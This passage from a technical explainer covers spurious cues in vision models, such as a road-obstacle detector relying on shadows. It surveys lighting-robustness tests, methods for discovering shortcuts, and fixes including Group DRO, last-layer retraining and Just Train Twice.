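The rate is 5/15, or 33%. A model that strictly followed the rule "shadow means obstacle" would score 100%, and one that ignored shadows would score 0%. Overall accuracy falls only slightly, from 15 right answers to 14, because the change corrects almost as many errors as it causes.

The direction of the changes is also evidence that the model relies on the shadow. All nine changed answers become "obstacle" when a shadow appears and "clear" when one disappears. Changes in no consistent direction would suggest that the model is unstable rather than that it treats the shadow as a sign of an obstacle.

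*RoboCasa-Shift* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how dimmer light affects a robot policy, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The policy attempted four simulated household tasks from 20 starting situations each, first in normal light and then at 80%, 60% and 40% of that level. Everything else stayed the same, including the random numbers that the policy used. In normal light, the policy succeeded in 59 of the 80 attempts. At 40% light, 10 of those successes became failures, equivalent to a flipped rate of 17%, but 8 failures became successes, so the success rate fell by only 2.5 percentage points. At 60% light, the policy lost 5 successes and gained 7. Dimming probably tipped borderline attempts one way or the other more than it made the tasks harder. Heavy blur, by contrast, turned all 59 successes into failures and produced no new successes.

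Some outcomes change even when nobody changes the cue. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (Cowling, 2026) reports an accidental repeat in which the same policy ran twice on a real robot arm, ten minutes apart and in similar light. The arm had to put a ball in a basket from ten starting positions. It succeeded seven times in each run, but the outcomes matched at only six positions. Two of the first run's seven successes therefore became failures in the second, a rate of 29% with no deliberate change. Ten attempts per run are far too few to estimate that rate precisely, but they show why a robot test needs repeated runs under unchanged conditions. A typical image classifier gives the same answer every time it processes the same file, so the main concern there is whether the edit changed something besides the shadow.

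A high rate is not always a fault. The core feature in the road task is the obstacle, but in some tasks it is the shadows. *SpatialCast* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave one such task to vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. Each model received a rendered image and a description of how the light would move, then had to choose the resulting image from four candidates. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was right 81.3% of the time with the full images and 81.7% with the cast shadows kept but other shading removed. With the shadows erased, its accuracy fell to 25.0%, the same as guessing.

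### Showing the cue without the object

Images of clear roads with shadows already show the cue without an obstacle, but most of those shadows come from trees, buildings and lamp posts. A stricter test is to erase an obstacle from a photograph but leave its shadow, then compare the result with the same photograph with both erased. If the model outputs "obstacle" for 40 of 100 roads with only the shadow and for 3 of 100 bare roads, the shadow raises the rate of "obstacle" outputs by 37 percentage points. The engineer should use the same erasing tool for both versions, in case the model mistakes a smudge left by the tool for an object.

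A similar test exposed a shortcut in networks trained on ImageNet. As Lee and colleagues recount, most of the training images of cartons carry a watermark. When someone adds a watermark to another picture, these networks tend to label it "carton".

*Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) applies the idea to lane detection. Its rendered roads include shadows from guardrails and streetlights that resemble painted lane markings. A detector that traces one of these shadows as a lane may have learned that shadows and markings occur together, or it may mistake a thin shadow for paint. The obstacle test has the same ambiguity, since a compact dark patch can look like a tyre. Testing shadows of many shapes helps, because a model that has learned a general link between shadows and obstacles should also respond to shadows that look nothing like an object.

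### Rendered scenes, edited photographs and real pairs

To change a shadow, an engineer can render a scene on a computer, edit a photograph, or photograph the same scene twice.

| Method | What the engineer controls | False signals it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered scenes | Object, light and camera, all exactly | Unrealistic surfaces or shadows; no automatic camera adjustments |
| Edited photographs | The edited region, with the rest of a real scene unchanged | Traces of the editing tool, damage to nearby objects, shadows of the wrong shape |
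| Real paired photographs | Object, camera position and lamps | Automatic camera adjustments, effects of printing or display, anything that moved between shots |

Rendering makes it easy to run many matched tests, and robotics researchers use it heavily. Their results on lighting vary widely. In *RoboLab* (2026), robot policies succeeded in 90–100% of attempts at two basic tasks despite added shadows, shifts in the colour of the light and 500-fold changes in its intensity. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) reports that six models averaged 95.42% success under lighting changes, compared with 58.26% when the camera changed.

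*Color Equivariant Representations Enable Illumination Robust Diffusion Policies* (2026) gives much lower figures for lighting variants that add cast shadows. A standard diffusion policy, which generates movements by gradually removing noise from random ones, averaged 39.9%. Training with random colour changes raised this to 50.0%, and a network designed to handle colour shifts reached 69.1%. This work and *IndustrialVLA-Bench* both used the LIBERO-Plus simulated tests, so the simulator doesn't explain the gap. The policies differed, and an average over many kinds of lighting change can hide a weakness to shadows. An engineer can't assume that a road model will handle shadows well just because some robot policies do.

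Edited photographs keep the detail of a real scene. Morita, Kitada and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did the Light Come From?*, started from pairs of photographs of the same place with and without an object. They estimated the strength of the shadow at each pixel as

1 − (brightness with the object / brightness without it).

If a patch of ground has brightness 100 without the object and 60 with it, the shadow's strength there is 0.4. The researchers used this measure to build three versions of each scene: one with the correct shadow, one without a shadow, and one with the object and its shadow mirrored so that the shadow conflicted with the light. Three people checked the scenes, and any of them could reject a scene. Only 458 of 2,715 scenes passed the whole selection process.

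The best of 21 vision-language models, Gemini-3.1-pro, could tell whether a visible shadow fell left or right 92.4% of the time. When it had to choose between the correct and mirrored versions, it scored only 63.0%, compared with 50% for guessing and 90.9% for people. Mirroring also reverses the object, so backward lettering could have revealed some answers. That would have made the task easier, so it can't explain the low scores. The researchers tested the commercial models in June 2026, and newer ones may do better. On a different task using real photographs with known lamp positions, Li and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra identified the effects or direction of lighting changes 81.5% of the time, compared with 34.4% for guessing.

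Image generators can make more ambitious edits, but they can also alter parts of the image that should stay the same. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, call this "edits leakage". They measured its effect on 13 models that label every pixel of an image, using a score based on the overlap between predicted and true regions. The average score was 84.43 on the original photographs and 79.64 after the generator changed the weather. When the generator reproduced the photographs without any intended change, the score was 83.19, so about a quarter of the apparent effect of weather came from the generator.

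A shadow test needs the same control. The engineer can remove a shadow, paint it back with the same tool and count how many answers change. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) takes a related precaution by having the image generator redraw the unedited images too, so that both sets carry its traces. People still have to inspect the results. Only 110 of that paper's 302 edited images for a counting task were usable, compared with 120 of 135 for a colour task.

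Synthetic shadows can also have the wrong geometry. *ShadowCast* (2026), which adds shadows to aerial images for training, makes each shadow by shifting a copy of the object's outline a random distance. It ignores the object's height, so a tall tree can get a shadow that is too short. A model tested on such shadows might change its answer because they look odd, even if it handles real shadows well.

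Real photographs avoid these faults but have others. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) introduced ImageNet-ES, a dataset made by photographing 2,000 images on a screen with the room light on and off, under many camera settings. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested Lens, a system that chooses the camera settings at which a model is most confident, on 192,000 new photographs of 1,000 printed images taken under six lighting conditions.

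In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) reprinted and rephotographed 20 of the same images, using four combinations of print size and camera zoom. On the released photographs of those images, average accuracy was 28.4% with automatic exposure and 49.0% with Lens. In the new sets, average accuracy with automatic exposure ranged from 53.9% to 87.6%, depending only on print size and zoom, and Lens did slightly worse in all four. The sample is small and the lighting didn't exactly match the original, but printing and framing affected accuracy enough to change which method looked better.

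Automatic exposure can also cancel a test's intended change. In the main part of his experiment, Cowling cut the light in the room from about 520 to 45 lux. Four robot policies succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts in normal light and 19 of 40 in low light. But the images themselves darkened far less than the room. Their average brightness dropped 3% for the front camera and 19% for the one on the wrist, probably because automatic exposure made up for most of the lost light. The policies never received truly dark images, so the experiment provides little evidence of how they would handle them.

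A lighting test should measure the brightness of the images as well as the room, because a camera's automatic exposure can compensate for dimmer light. Locking the exposure tests the model's response to darkness, while leaving it on automatic tests the camera and model together, as they would work in a car. Cast shadows need a separate test because automatic exposure doesn't remove them. *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (2026) reports both kinds of test. Researchers dimmed the lights around a robot in one condition and added a bulb that cast shadows across its workspace in another.

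## Finding cues that nobody suspected

An engineer has to think of shadows as a possible cue before removing them from test images. Cues can go unsuspected, as bubbles did when people photographed insects in alcohol. Several methods search for such cues without needing a list of suspected cues. They return candidates, usually as sets of images, and a person still has to work out what the images in each set have in common.

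### Clustering heat maps

A heat map marks each pixel of an image by how much it contributed to the model's answer. Layer-wise relevance propagation is one way to compute it. The method starts with the model's score and works backwards through the network. Each unit divides its share of the score among the units that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed, until the whole score is divided among the pixels. In the two-feature road model, an obstacle with a shadow gets 3 points from the shadow and 1 from the object, so the shadow's pixels would receive three quarters of the relevance, ignoring the constant.

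Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used heat maps to compare two classifiers on a standard set of 9,963 photographs. Both were good at recognising horses. The neural network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider. The heat maps for the other classifier, an older type of model, centred on a tag in the lower left corner of some pictures that named the photograph's source. Nobody had noticed these tags, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures.

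Heat maps of horses without the tag could look harmless, so an engineer might have to read a great many before finding the problem. The same researchers therefore proposed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heat maps first:

1. Compute a heat map for every image of one class and shrink it to a coarse grid.
2. Measure how similar each pair of heat maps is, for example with exp(−d² / 2σ²), where d is the distance between them and σ sets how fast similarity falls. At d = σ the similarity is 0.61, and at d = 3σ it is 0.01.
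3. Link each heat map to its nearest neighbours and compute a few coordinates that place strongly linked heat maps close together. (These are eigenvectors of a matrix built from the links, hence "spectral".)
4. Look for clusters in these coordinates and inspect the images in each.

For the older classifier, SpRAy divided the horse pictures into four clusters. One showed horses with riders, and another showed hurdles and other riding equipment. The remaining two contained the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones.

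SpRAy also found a cue that the neural network was using, although its heat maps for horses had looked sensible. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the others at the edges. The padding in aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand. When they changed the padding, the network's output for aeroplanes changed strongly.

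### What heat maps miss

The tag and padded edge in these examples are favourable cases for heat maps because each has a definite place in the image. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested harder cases in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, with a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background added to one class. When networks relied on the tag, heat maps highlighted it in images that contained it. The heat maps didn't reliably reveal the blur, even to someone who knew about it. They also gave false alarms, highlighting the tag for networks that didn't use it.

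The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, how likely they were to recommend using a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. For a model that relied on a planted cue, the median answer was 4 without any explanation and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation, including heat maps. The explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. When the researchers warned participants about possible cues, only one method brought the median down to 2. That method measures how strongly a concept chosen by the user affects the model's answer, so it is little help in finding a cue the user hasn't thought of.

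Lighting, like the blur, is hard to identify from a heat map. A cast shadow has a location, so a heat map that highlights bare asphalt next to a tyre is a fairly good clue. But overall brightness affects the whole image. If a model relies on it, the relevance may spread over the whole image or fall on the obstacle itself, and the heat map can't show whether the brightness of those pixels mattered or the shape they form.

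SpRAy can partly avoid this problem by clustering the relevance of the network's internal features instead of the relevance of pixels. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, from April 2026, did this with images of a small square on a plain background, where the planted cue was the background's brightness. SpRAy separated bright from dark backgrounds almost perfectly, and the separation was cleaner in a middle layer than in the last layer before the output. SpRAy can therefore detect a global brightness cue that a pixel heat map can miss, at least in very simple images.

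SpRAy performed much worse on realistic images with severe imbalance. Most of the study's data sets had 1,000 images, and the smallest groups had 10 each. In one set of faces, a bold watermark usually went with a smile. SpRAy assigned 30 images to the group "not smiling, bold watermark", but only 6 (20%) belonged there. When the cue was the person's gender and the label was hair colour, the researchers couldn't obtain usable groups. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they tried many settings and then drew the boundaries by hand on two-dimensional plots. They knew which cue to look for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have got the same results.

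Some of the failures are more encouraging than they look, because SpRAy found cues that nobody had planted. In a set of tissue images, it grouped pictures by a black bar that covered part of the image and happened to occur in only one class. In the hair-colour set, it often grouped faces by background colour. These cues spoiled the researchers' attempt to label the planted ones, but an engineer searching for unsuspected cues would want to know about both. It is also harder to give every image the correct group label than to draw attention to a cue. The road data, with 500 images in each of its smaller groups, would be an easier test than groups of 10.

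### Searching for clusters of errors

Slice discovery methods look for slices, which are clusters of similar images on which a model often fails. They need labelled images, the model's predictions, and features for each image from a visual encoder. Domino, a method from 2022, represents images and text in the same feature space, so it can also suggest a phrase that describes each slice. FACTS (First Amplify Correlations and Then Slice), from 2023, first trains a model to depend on shortcuts more heavily than usual, which makes the images that contradict those shortcuts easier to separate from the rest.

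On a random test set of 2,000 road images, the shadow rule misclassifies 200: it gets 100 obstacles without shadows and 100 clear roads with shadows wrong. If the features distinguish these images from the others, the engineer gets two slices with an error rate of 100%, against 10% overall, and has to notice that both involve shadows. With only 100 test images, each slice would contain about five images, too few to distinguish a pattern from chance.

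Slice discovery can group dark or hazy scenes even when no single region sets them apart, because the features describe whole images. That makes it a more natural starting point for lighting cues than a pixel heat map. But a slice of night failures may only reflect that dark images are harder, so the engineer still has to compare all four groups.

### Bird feeders without birds

A model can also rely on a cue that causes no errors in testing, because the test images never show the cue without the object. Looking for clusters of errors will not reveal it. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for such cues.

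Their method starts with the 2,048 weighted features that the network's final layer adds up to score an image as "hummingbird". The researchers collected these for all the hummingbird training images and applied principal component analysis, which finds the combinations that vary most from image to image. The score then splits exactly into

score = constant + α₁ + α₂ + … + α₂₀₄₈,

where each α is the contribution of one combination. A combination with a large positive α pushes the answer towards "hummingbird", whether it responds to a beak or to something else in the picture.

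To see what a combination responds to, the researchers looked at the training images with the largest α. They also generated a picture by starting from plain grey and changing the pixels, within a limit, to make α as large as possible. With an ordinary network this produces meaningless noise, so they used an adversarially robust network, one trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to its input, which produces pictures containing recognisable things. For each class, they made pictures for the 128 combinations that varied most and kept the ten pictures that the network most confidently assigned to the class.

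A researcher then inspected the ten candidates for every class. A candidate counted as spurious if the generated picture mainly showed an object that didn't belong to the class, the top five training images showed the same object, and their heat maps fell mostly outside the class object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, in 233 classes.

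One of the hummingbird combinations produced a picture of a bird feeder with no bird. About 15% of the hummingbird training photographs showed a feeder, and another 15% showed part of one. An earlier search of ImageNet, which examined single features instead of combinations, had missed the feeder.

The researchers then looked for real photographs of such mistakes, because a generated picture doesn't prove that real feeders fool the network. They sorted the 9 million photographs in OpenImages, a public collection, by the α of the suspicious combination. From the top 625 that the robust network classified as "hummingbird", they kept the 77 that contained no hummingbird and that three ordinary ImageNet networks also classified as "hummingbird". Many of these showed red flowers, because OpenImages has few hummingbird feeders. The researchers therefore searched Flickr for more feeders and filtered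 those results too. In the photographs they present, all four networks classify feeders without hummingbirds as "hummingbird", even feeders with bees on them, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

The same search found that the networks classified some images of graffiti as freight cars and some images of eucalyptus leaves as koalas. Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal these errors. Another cue did lower accuracy on ImageNet's own classes. Jets of water appear more often with fireboats than with fountains, and the networks mistook many fountains for fireboats.

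From these results the researchers built Spurious ImageNet, which has 75 photographs for each of 100 cues, all without the class object. A network's score is the probability that it rates a random test image of the class as more likely to belong to the class than a random image of the cue alone. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives 0.5. One large network, ConvNeXt-L, averaged 0.803 when trained only on ImageNet and 0.910 when first trained on a version with about 21,000 classes. Some of those classes, such as "bird feeder", are cues in the smaller version. Models trained on still larger collections from the web did no better. The scores show that networks with very different designs learned many of the same cues from the same data, but they don't measure how often the cues cause errors in everyday pictures, because the researchers selected each photograph partly for fooling at least two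 of four networks.

The method has two weaknesses for finding lighting cues. The person inspecting the candidates looked for objects, so they might miss a cue like dim light. The combinations also capture only what varies within a class. If every obstacle in the road data had a shadow, the shadow would be part of the constant and wouldn't appear in any combination. With 500 shadowless obstacles among 5,000, the shadow should vary enough to appear.

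### Searching by region

Vision-language models that match images with captions, such as CLIP, need a somewhat different search because teams often fine-tune them on a small, specialised collection of captioned images, with no class labels to reveal an imbalance. *RAVL* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for these models that examines parts of images. It cites earlier evidence that clusters of whole images often correspond poorly to anything a person can name.

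Their method, RaVL, needs a labelled set of validation images. It divides each image into regions, converts the regions into features with the model under test, and clusters them, so that flowers from many different photographs end up together. Then it asks two things of each cluster. The influence score covers wrongly classified images that contain the cluster's feature, from classes where accuracy is lower with the feature than without it. It is the share of these images in which the region most similar to the wrong answer belongs to the cluster. RaVL discards clusters that score below 0.25 and ranks the rest by performance gap. For each class, the gap is

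w × (accuracy with the feature − accuracy without it),

where w is twice the smaller number of images divided by the total. The absolute values, added up over the classes, give the ranking.

Suppose 100 validation images show birds, 20 of them with flowers. If the model is right on 40% of those 20 and on 90% of the others, w is 2 × 20 / 100 = 0.4 and the gap is 0.4 × (0.4 − 0.9) = −0.2. The weight keeps a group of only a couple of images from topping the list by chance, but it also moves rare groups down. If only 2 of the 100 images had flowers, w would be 0.04, so the gap for that class could be at most 0.04 in size.

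The researchers tested RaVL on 654 models that had demonstrably learned a planted cue. On average, 61.8% of the ten most typical regions in RaVL's top cluster contained the cue, rising to 91.1% for the models that depended on the cue most. Domino's average was 17.1%, lower than the 21.2% from putting the regions in random order. The comparison puts Domino at a disadvantage, because it was designed for whole images and the researchers had to adapt it to regions. They also gave every method correct outlines of the objects, which an engineer usually wouldn't have.

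In models released by other groups, RaVL found cues that nobody had planted. CLIP recognised 79.4% of fast-food restaurants in images with shop signs and 31.2% in images without them. Among X-rays showing an enlarged heart, a medical version of CLIP recognised the condition in 35.3% of those with metal clips from the patient's clothing and 20.0% of those without. A shop sign is arguably fair evidence of a restaurant, but a clothing clip is irrelevant to whether a heart is enlarged. RaVL ranks both cues in the same way, so a person has to judge whether each is legitimate.

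Whether an engineer discovers that a model relies on shadows on a road depends largely on how the engineer divides the image. A tool that outlines objects may never outline a shadow, while a plain grid would include it, though perhaps cut into pieces.

### Several shortcuts in one data set

A heat map averaged over a whole data set can hide that a model uses different cues in different images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, August 2026) addresses this by comparing three networks. The first is the network being audited. The second, a reference network, learns the same task from data in which the groups are about equal in size. The third learns to predict a suspect attribute, such as the hospital an image came from. If the audited network's heat map matches the attribute network's in ways that the reference network's doesn't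 explain, the matching regions are possible shortcuts. The method then sorts the images into recurring patterns, of which there were eight in the main experiments.

Across five data sets and two network designs, these patterns helped locate errors. The researchers estimated each pattern's error rate on half of the test images and used it to rank the other half by risk. The 20% of images ranked riskiest contained between 31.5% and 73.8% of all errors. A simpler ranking, by how weakly the audited heat map agreed with the reference one, found more errors than the main version of the patterns in nine of ten cases. The patterns are therefore useful mainly for showing where the suspicious regions are. In chest X-rays, for instance, the shortcut regions were mostly outside the lungs.

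Two networks of the same design, trained separately on the same task, shared only about 26% to 53% of their riskiest images. A team that retrains its model should therefore repeat the audit instead of reusing the old list.

The method needs a suspected attribute and labels for it. Achara and colleagues suggest running slice discovery first to propose attributes, then auditing them one at a time. The method is also weaker on diffuse cues. In the tissue and skin images, where staining or colour calibration can reveal an image's source, damping the suspected regions inside the network didn't reliably narrow the accuracy gap between groups. Overall brightness would probably cause the same difficulty.

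### Confirming a candidate

All of these searches can flag cues that the model doesn't use, so the last step is to edit the cue and check whether the model's output changes, as with the shadow edits described earlier. Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the source tag out of horse pictures, which greatly lowered the older classifier's "horse" score but barely changed the neural network's. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

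Adebayo and colleagues turn this kind of test into a number. Take images that lack the cue and that the model doesn't assign to the suspect class, add the cue, and calculate

spurious score = images the model now assigns to the suspect class / all images changed.

If adding a shadow to 200 images of clear roads changes 80 of the model's answers to "obstacle", the score is 0.4. In their experiments, the researchers took a score above 0.85 to mean that the model relied on the cue, and a score below 0.1 to mean that it did not. Those thresholds suited strong planted cues, but many real cues will have scores in between.

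Masking a suspicious region is a less reliable test, because the mask can disturb the model. When Achara and colleagues masked small, randomly chosen squares in tissue images, one type of network lost 22 to 24 percentage points of accuracy. Masking the regions that their method had marked as important for the task lowered its accuracy by only 4 to 10 points. A masking test therefore needs a control with random masks of the same size and number. Real photographs of the cue alone, like those Neuhaus and colleagues collected, avoid this problem, though someone may have to take new ones for a road model.

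| Kind of cue | Where to start | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, logo or border in a regular place | SpRAy on pixel heat maps | The model, many images of one class, a person to read the clusters | Very small groups may not form a cluster |
| Object that often accompanies the class | Feature combinations, checked on real photographs | A robust network and a large pool of images | Misses a cue present in every image of the class |
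| Local object, in a vision-language model | RaVL | Labelled validation images divided into regions | Gives rare groups little weight |
| Cast shadow | RaVL with a grid, or feature combinations | As above, with regions that include the ground | Shadows vary in shape and may not count as objects |
| Overall brightness, haze or colour cast | Slice discovery, or SpRAy on an internal layer | Labelled images that include enough failures, for slice discovery | Difficult conditions can look like a spurious cue |
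| Known attribute with an unknown location | Comparison of three networks' heat maps | Labels for the attribute and balanced training data | Weak on diffuse cues |

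## Choosing a fix

Once an engineer has confirmed that the road model relies on shadows, which fix to use depends largely on how many images have group labels. In the road data, a group label records both the right answer and whether the image contains a shadow. Some methods need these labels for every training image, some for a few hundred images, and some for none.

Researchers usually compare fixes on the Waterbirds dataset, where the background is a spurious cue for the type of bird. The training images fall into four groups of very unequal size.

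| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land are the counterexamples, about 5% of the total. Researchers use another 1,199 images with group labels as a validation set to choose settings before the final test.

### Group labels for every image

If every training image has a group label, the engineer can balance the groups so that the cue no longer predicts the answer. With the road data, the engineer could discard 4,000 images from each large group, leaving 500 of each kind, or train on each counterexample nine times as often as on an ordinary image. The most expensive option is to photograph 8,000 new counterexamples.

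Each option lowers P(obstacle | shadow) from 0.9 to 0.5, but discarding images removes most of the ordinary scenes, and repeating images makes it easier for the model to memorise the same 1,000 exceptions. New photographs avoid both problems if the engineer takes them in varied places and weather. Otherwise they may introduce a new cue. Balancing shadows can also leave the model relying more on another cue that is still unbalanced.

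In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues found that discarding or reweighting images worked about as well as the more complicated methods of the time. Both approaches were also faster and added no settings to tune. They concluded that group labels matter more for choosing between trained models than for training them.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues tested when they introduced Waterbirds, changes the goal of training instead of the data. It minimises

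max over groups g of (average loss on group g).

Suppose one road model has an average loss of 0.1 on each large group and 2.0 on each small group, while another has an average loss of 0.4 on all four groups. Ordinary training favours the first model because its average loss over all images is lower, at 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.29. Group DRO favours the second because its highest group loss is 0.4, compared with 2.0 for the first.

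In practice, the method gives each group a weight q, starting at 25% for four groups, and repeats two steps:

1. Multiply each group's q by exp(η × the group's loss), where η is a step size, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
2. Update the network by gradient descent, multiplying each image's loss by its group's q.

With η = 1, the first model's losses would raise each small group's weight to 43.5% and lower each large group's to 6.5% in a single round. The extra calculations add less than 5% to the running time.

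Group DRO does little for a network that has memorised its training images, because the loss is already close to zero in every group and there is almost nothing left to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues saw this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the spurious cue was gender. With standard settings, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% for both Group DRO and ordinary training.

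The researchers therefore kept the network from fitting its training images perfectly, by stopping training early or by penalising large weights far more than usual. On Waterbirds, they made the penalty 10,000 times as strong. Group DRO then reached 84.6% accuracy on the worst group, while ordinary training with the same penalty reached only 21.3%. A network that can't fit every image must get some wrong, and ordinary training keeps the average loss low by concentrating those errors in the rare groups.

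Small groups also tend to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. To allow for this, the researchers added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of images in the group and C is an adjustable constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

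After a wider search over settings, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% with ordinary training, 88.0% with equal sampling from all groups, and 91.4% with Group DRO, so equal sampling achieved most of the gain. On a text task, however, equal sampling did slightly worse than ordinary training, while Group DRO did 11 percentage points better.

### Group labels for a few hundred images

Labelling a few hundred images for shadows, rather than 10,000, may be enough if the network already has a good feature for the object but gives it too little weight, as in the two-feature road model. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that this is often the case.

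Researchers took networks trained on Waterbirds and tested them on pictures of birds against a plain grey background. One network's accuracy on the worst group was 73.8% with the original backgrounds and 93.7% with grey. For a network trained without any counterexamples, such as waterbirds on land, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. A network trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5%, so the biased networks had learned to recognise birds almost as well.

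Their repair, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), is a form of last-layer retraining:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on all the training images.
2. Collect a small set of images with equal numbers from each group, preferably images that the network hasn't trained on.
3. Freeze the learned features and discard the final layer.
4. Train a new final layer on the small set, with a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

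On Waterbirds, the researchers repeated the last step with ten random balanced subsets of the validation images and averaged the resulting weights. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, compared with 89.1% for networks trained on a small balanced subset of the training images. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. With the features already computed, DFR takes minutes to retrain the last layer on 1.2 million images using one graphics processor.

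The small set works better if its images are new to the network. The network may have memorised the counterexamples in its training set, which would leave the new layer little to correct. An engineer without spare images can reserve some before training begins. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) divides the training images this way, using one part to learn the features and the other to train the final layer. The only extra setting is the size of the split.

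Last-layer retraining can't supply a feature that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues found this limit using images that paired a digit with a vehicle, as in the experiment by Shah and colleagues. When the digit agreed with the label in every training image, the network's features didn't contain enough information about the vehicles for a new last layer to recognise them reliably. A road model could have the same problem if every obstacle in its training images had a shadow and no clear road did, especially when the obstacles are hard to recognise.

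### The shadow feature stays in the network

Last-layer retraining changes the weight of the shadow feature, but the earlier layers still compute the feature for every image. The model can therefore start using it again after a later training run.

Suppose the repaired road model computes

score = 0 × shadow + 4 × object − 2.

Every obstacle scores +2 and every clear road −2, so the model makes no mistakes. The engineer then fine-tunes it on the original images, of which 45% show an obstacle with a shadow and 5% a clear road with a shadow. With the loss used earlier for logistic regression, an image with a margin of 2 pushes the weight of any feature it contains with a strength of 1 / (1 + e²) ≈ 0.12. The average pushes are

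shadow: (0.45 − 0.05) × 0.12 ≈ 0.05

object: 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06.

The shadow weight starts to grow almost as fast as the object weight, even though the model has made no errors. On balanced images, the gradient on the shadow weight would be zero. This toy model would still answer correctly because its object feature is perfect. A real network may detect a small or distant obstacle only weakly, and the shadow could then determine its answer again.

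Kirichenko and colleagues report a similar reversal with texture. They tested networks on images that combine one object's shape with another's texture, and measured how often the networks classified them by shape. An ordinary ImageNet network did so 21.4% of the time. Training on a mixture of ordinary images and copies with altered textures raised this to 34.7%. But a network trained on such a mixture and then fine-tuned on ordinary images alone classified by shape only 20.5% of the time. That network still did better than the ordinary one on several other tests, so it probably kept useful shape features but gave them less weight in the last layer.

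Removing the cue from the features altogether would be safer, but this is difficult even when the engineer knows what the cue is. Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, tried it on Waterbirds with frozen networks. A new final layer that used all 2,048 features of one network reached 60.2% accuracy on the worst group. Keeping only the 100 features that responded most to the bird relative to the background raised that accuracy to 67.7%.

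The researchers then used the group labels to recombine the features into separate parts for bird, background and everything else. Using only the bird part gave 78.7%, and trimming it further gave 81.7%, close to the 82.9% from training on balanced data. For another network, DINOv2, deleting individual features made results worse, probably because its features mix bird and background. In a real road model, the "shadow feature" may likewise be spread across many numbers that also help detect obstacles.

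Removing a spurious cue doesn't always lower accuracy much. Neuhaus and colleagues report that their SpuFix method reduced networks' dependence on ImageNet cues such as bird feeders with almost no loss of test accuracy.

### Learning from a first model's errors

If the training images have no group labels, a first model's mistakes can help to locate the counterexamples. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, do this in two stages:

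1. Train an ordinary model for a limited time and collect the training images that it misclassifies. These form the error set E.
2. Train a second model on all the images, counting each image in E λ times.

The second model minimises

λ × (sum of losses over E) + (sum of losses over all other images).

If the first road model followed the shadow rule exactly, E would contain the 1,000 counterexamples, and λ = 9 would balance the groups. But if the first model trains for too long, it memorises the counterexamples and E ends up empty. On Waterbirds, training the first model for 40 to 60 passes through the data worked well.

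The actual error set for Waterbirds contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19% of the set. About half of the set was waterbirds on water, which are not counterexamples. The researchers think the first model misclassified these because only 23% of the training images showed waterbirds. Giving the waterbirds on water extra weight still helped, since removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%.

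Just Train Twice still needs group labels for the validation images, so that settings can be chosen by worst-group accuracy. When the researchers chose settings by average accuracy instead, accuracy on the worst group was 62.5%, lower than the 72.6% from ordinary training. A validation set of 119 labelled images was enough to reach 86.9% on the worst group, but with about 60 images accuracy fell to 76.0%.

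| Method | Images with group labels, apart from those used to choose settings | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, after repair | Average, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sampling of groups | All training images | 63.7% | 88.0% | 95.1% |
| Group DRO | All training images | 63.7% | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | A small balanced set | 74.9% | 92.9% | 94.2% |
| Just Train Twice | None | 72.6% | 86.7% | 93.3% |

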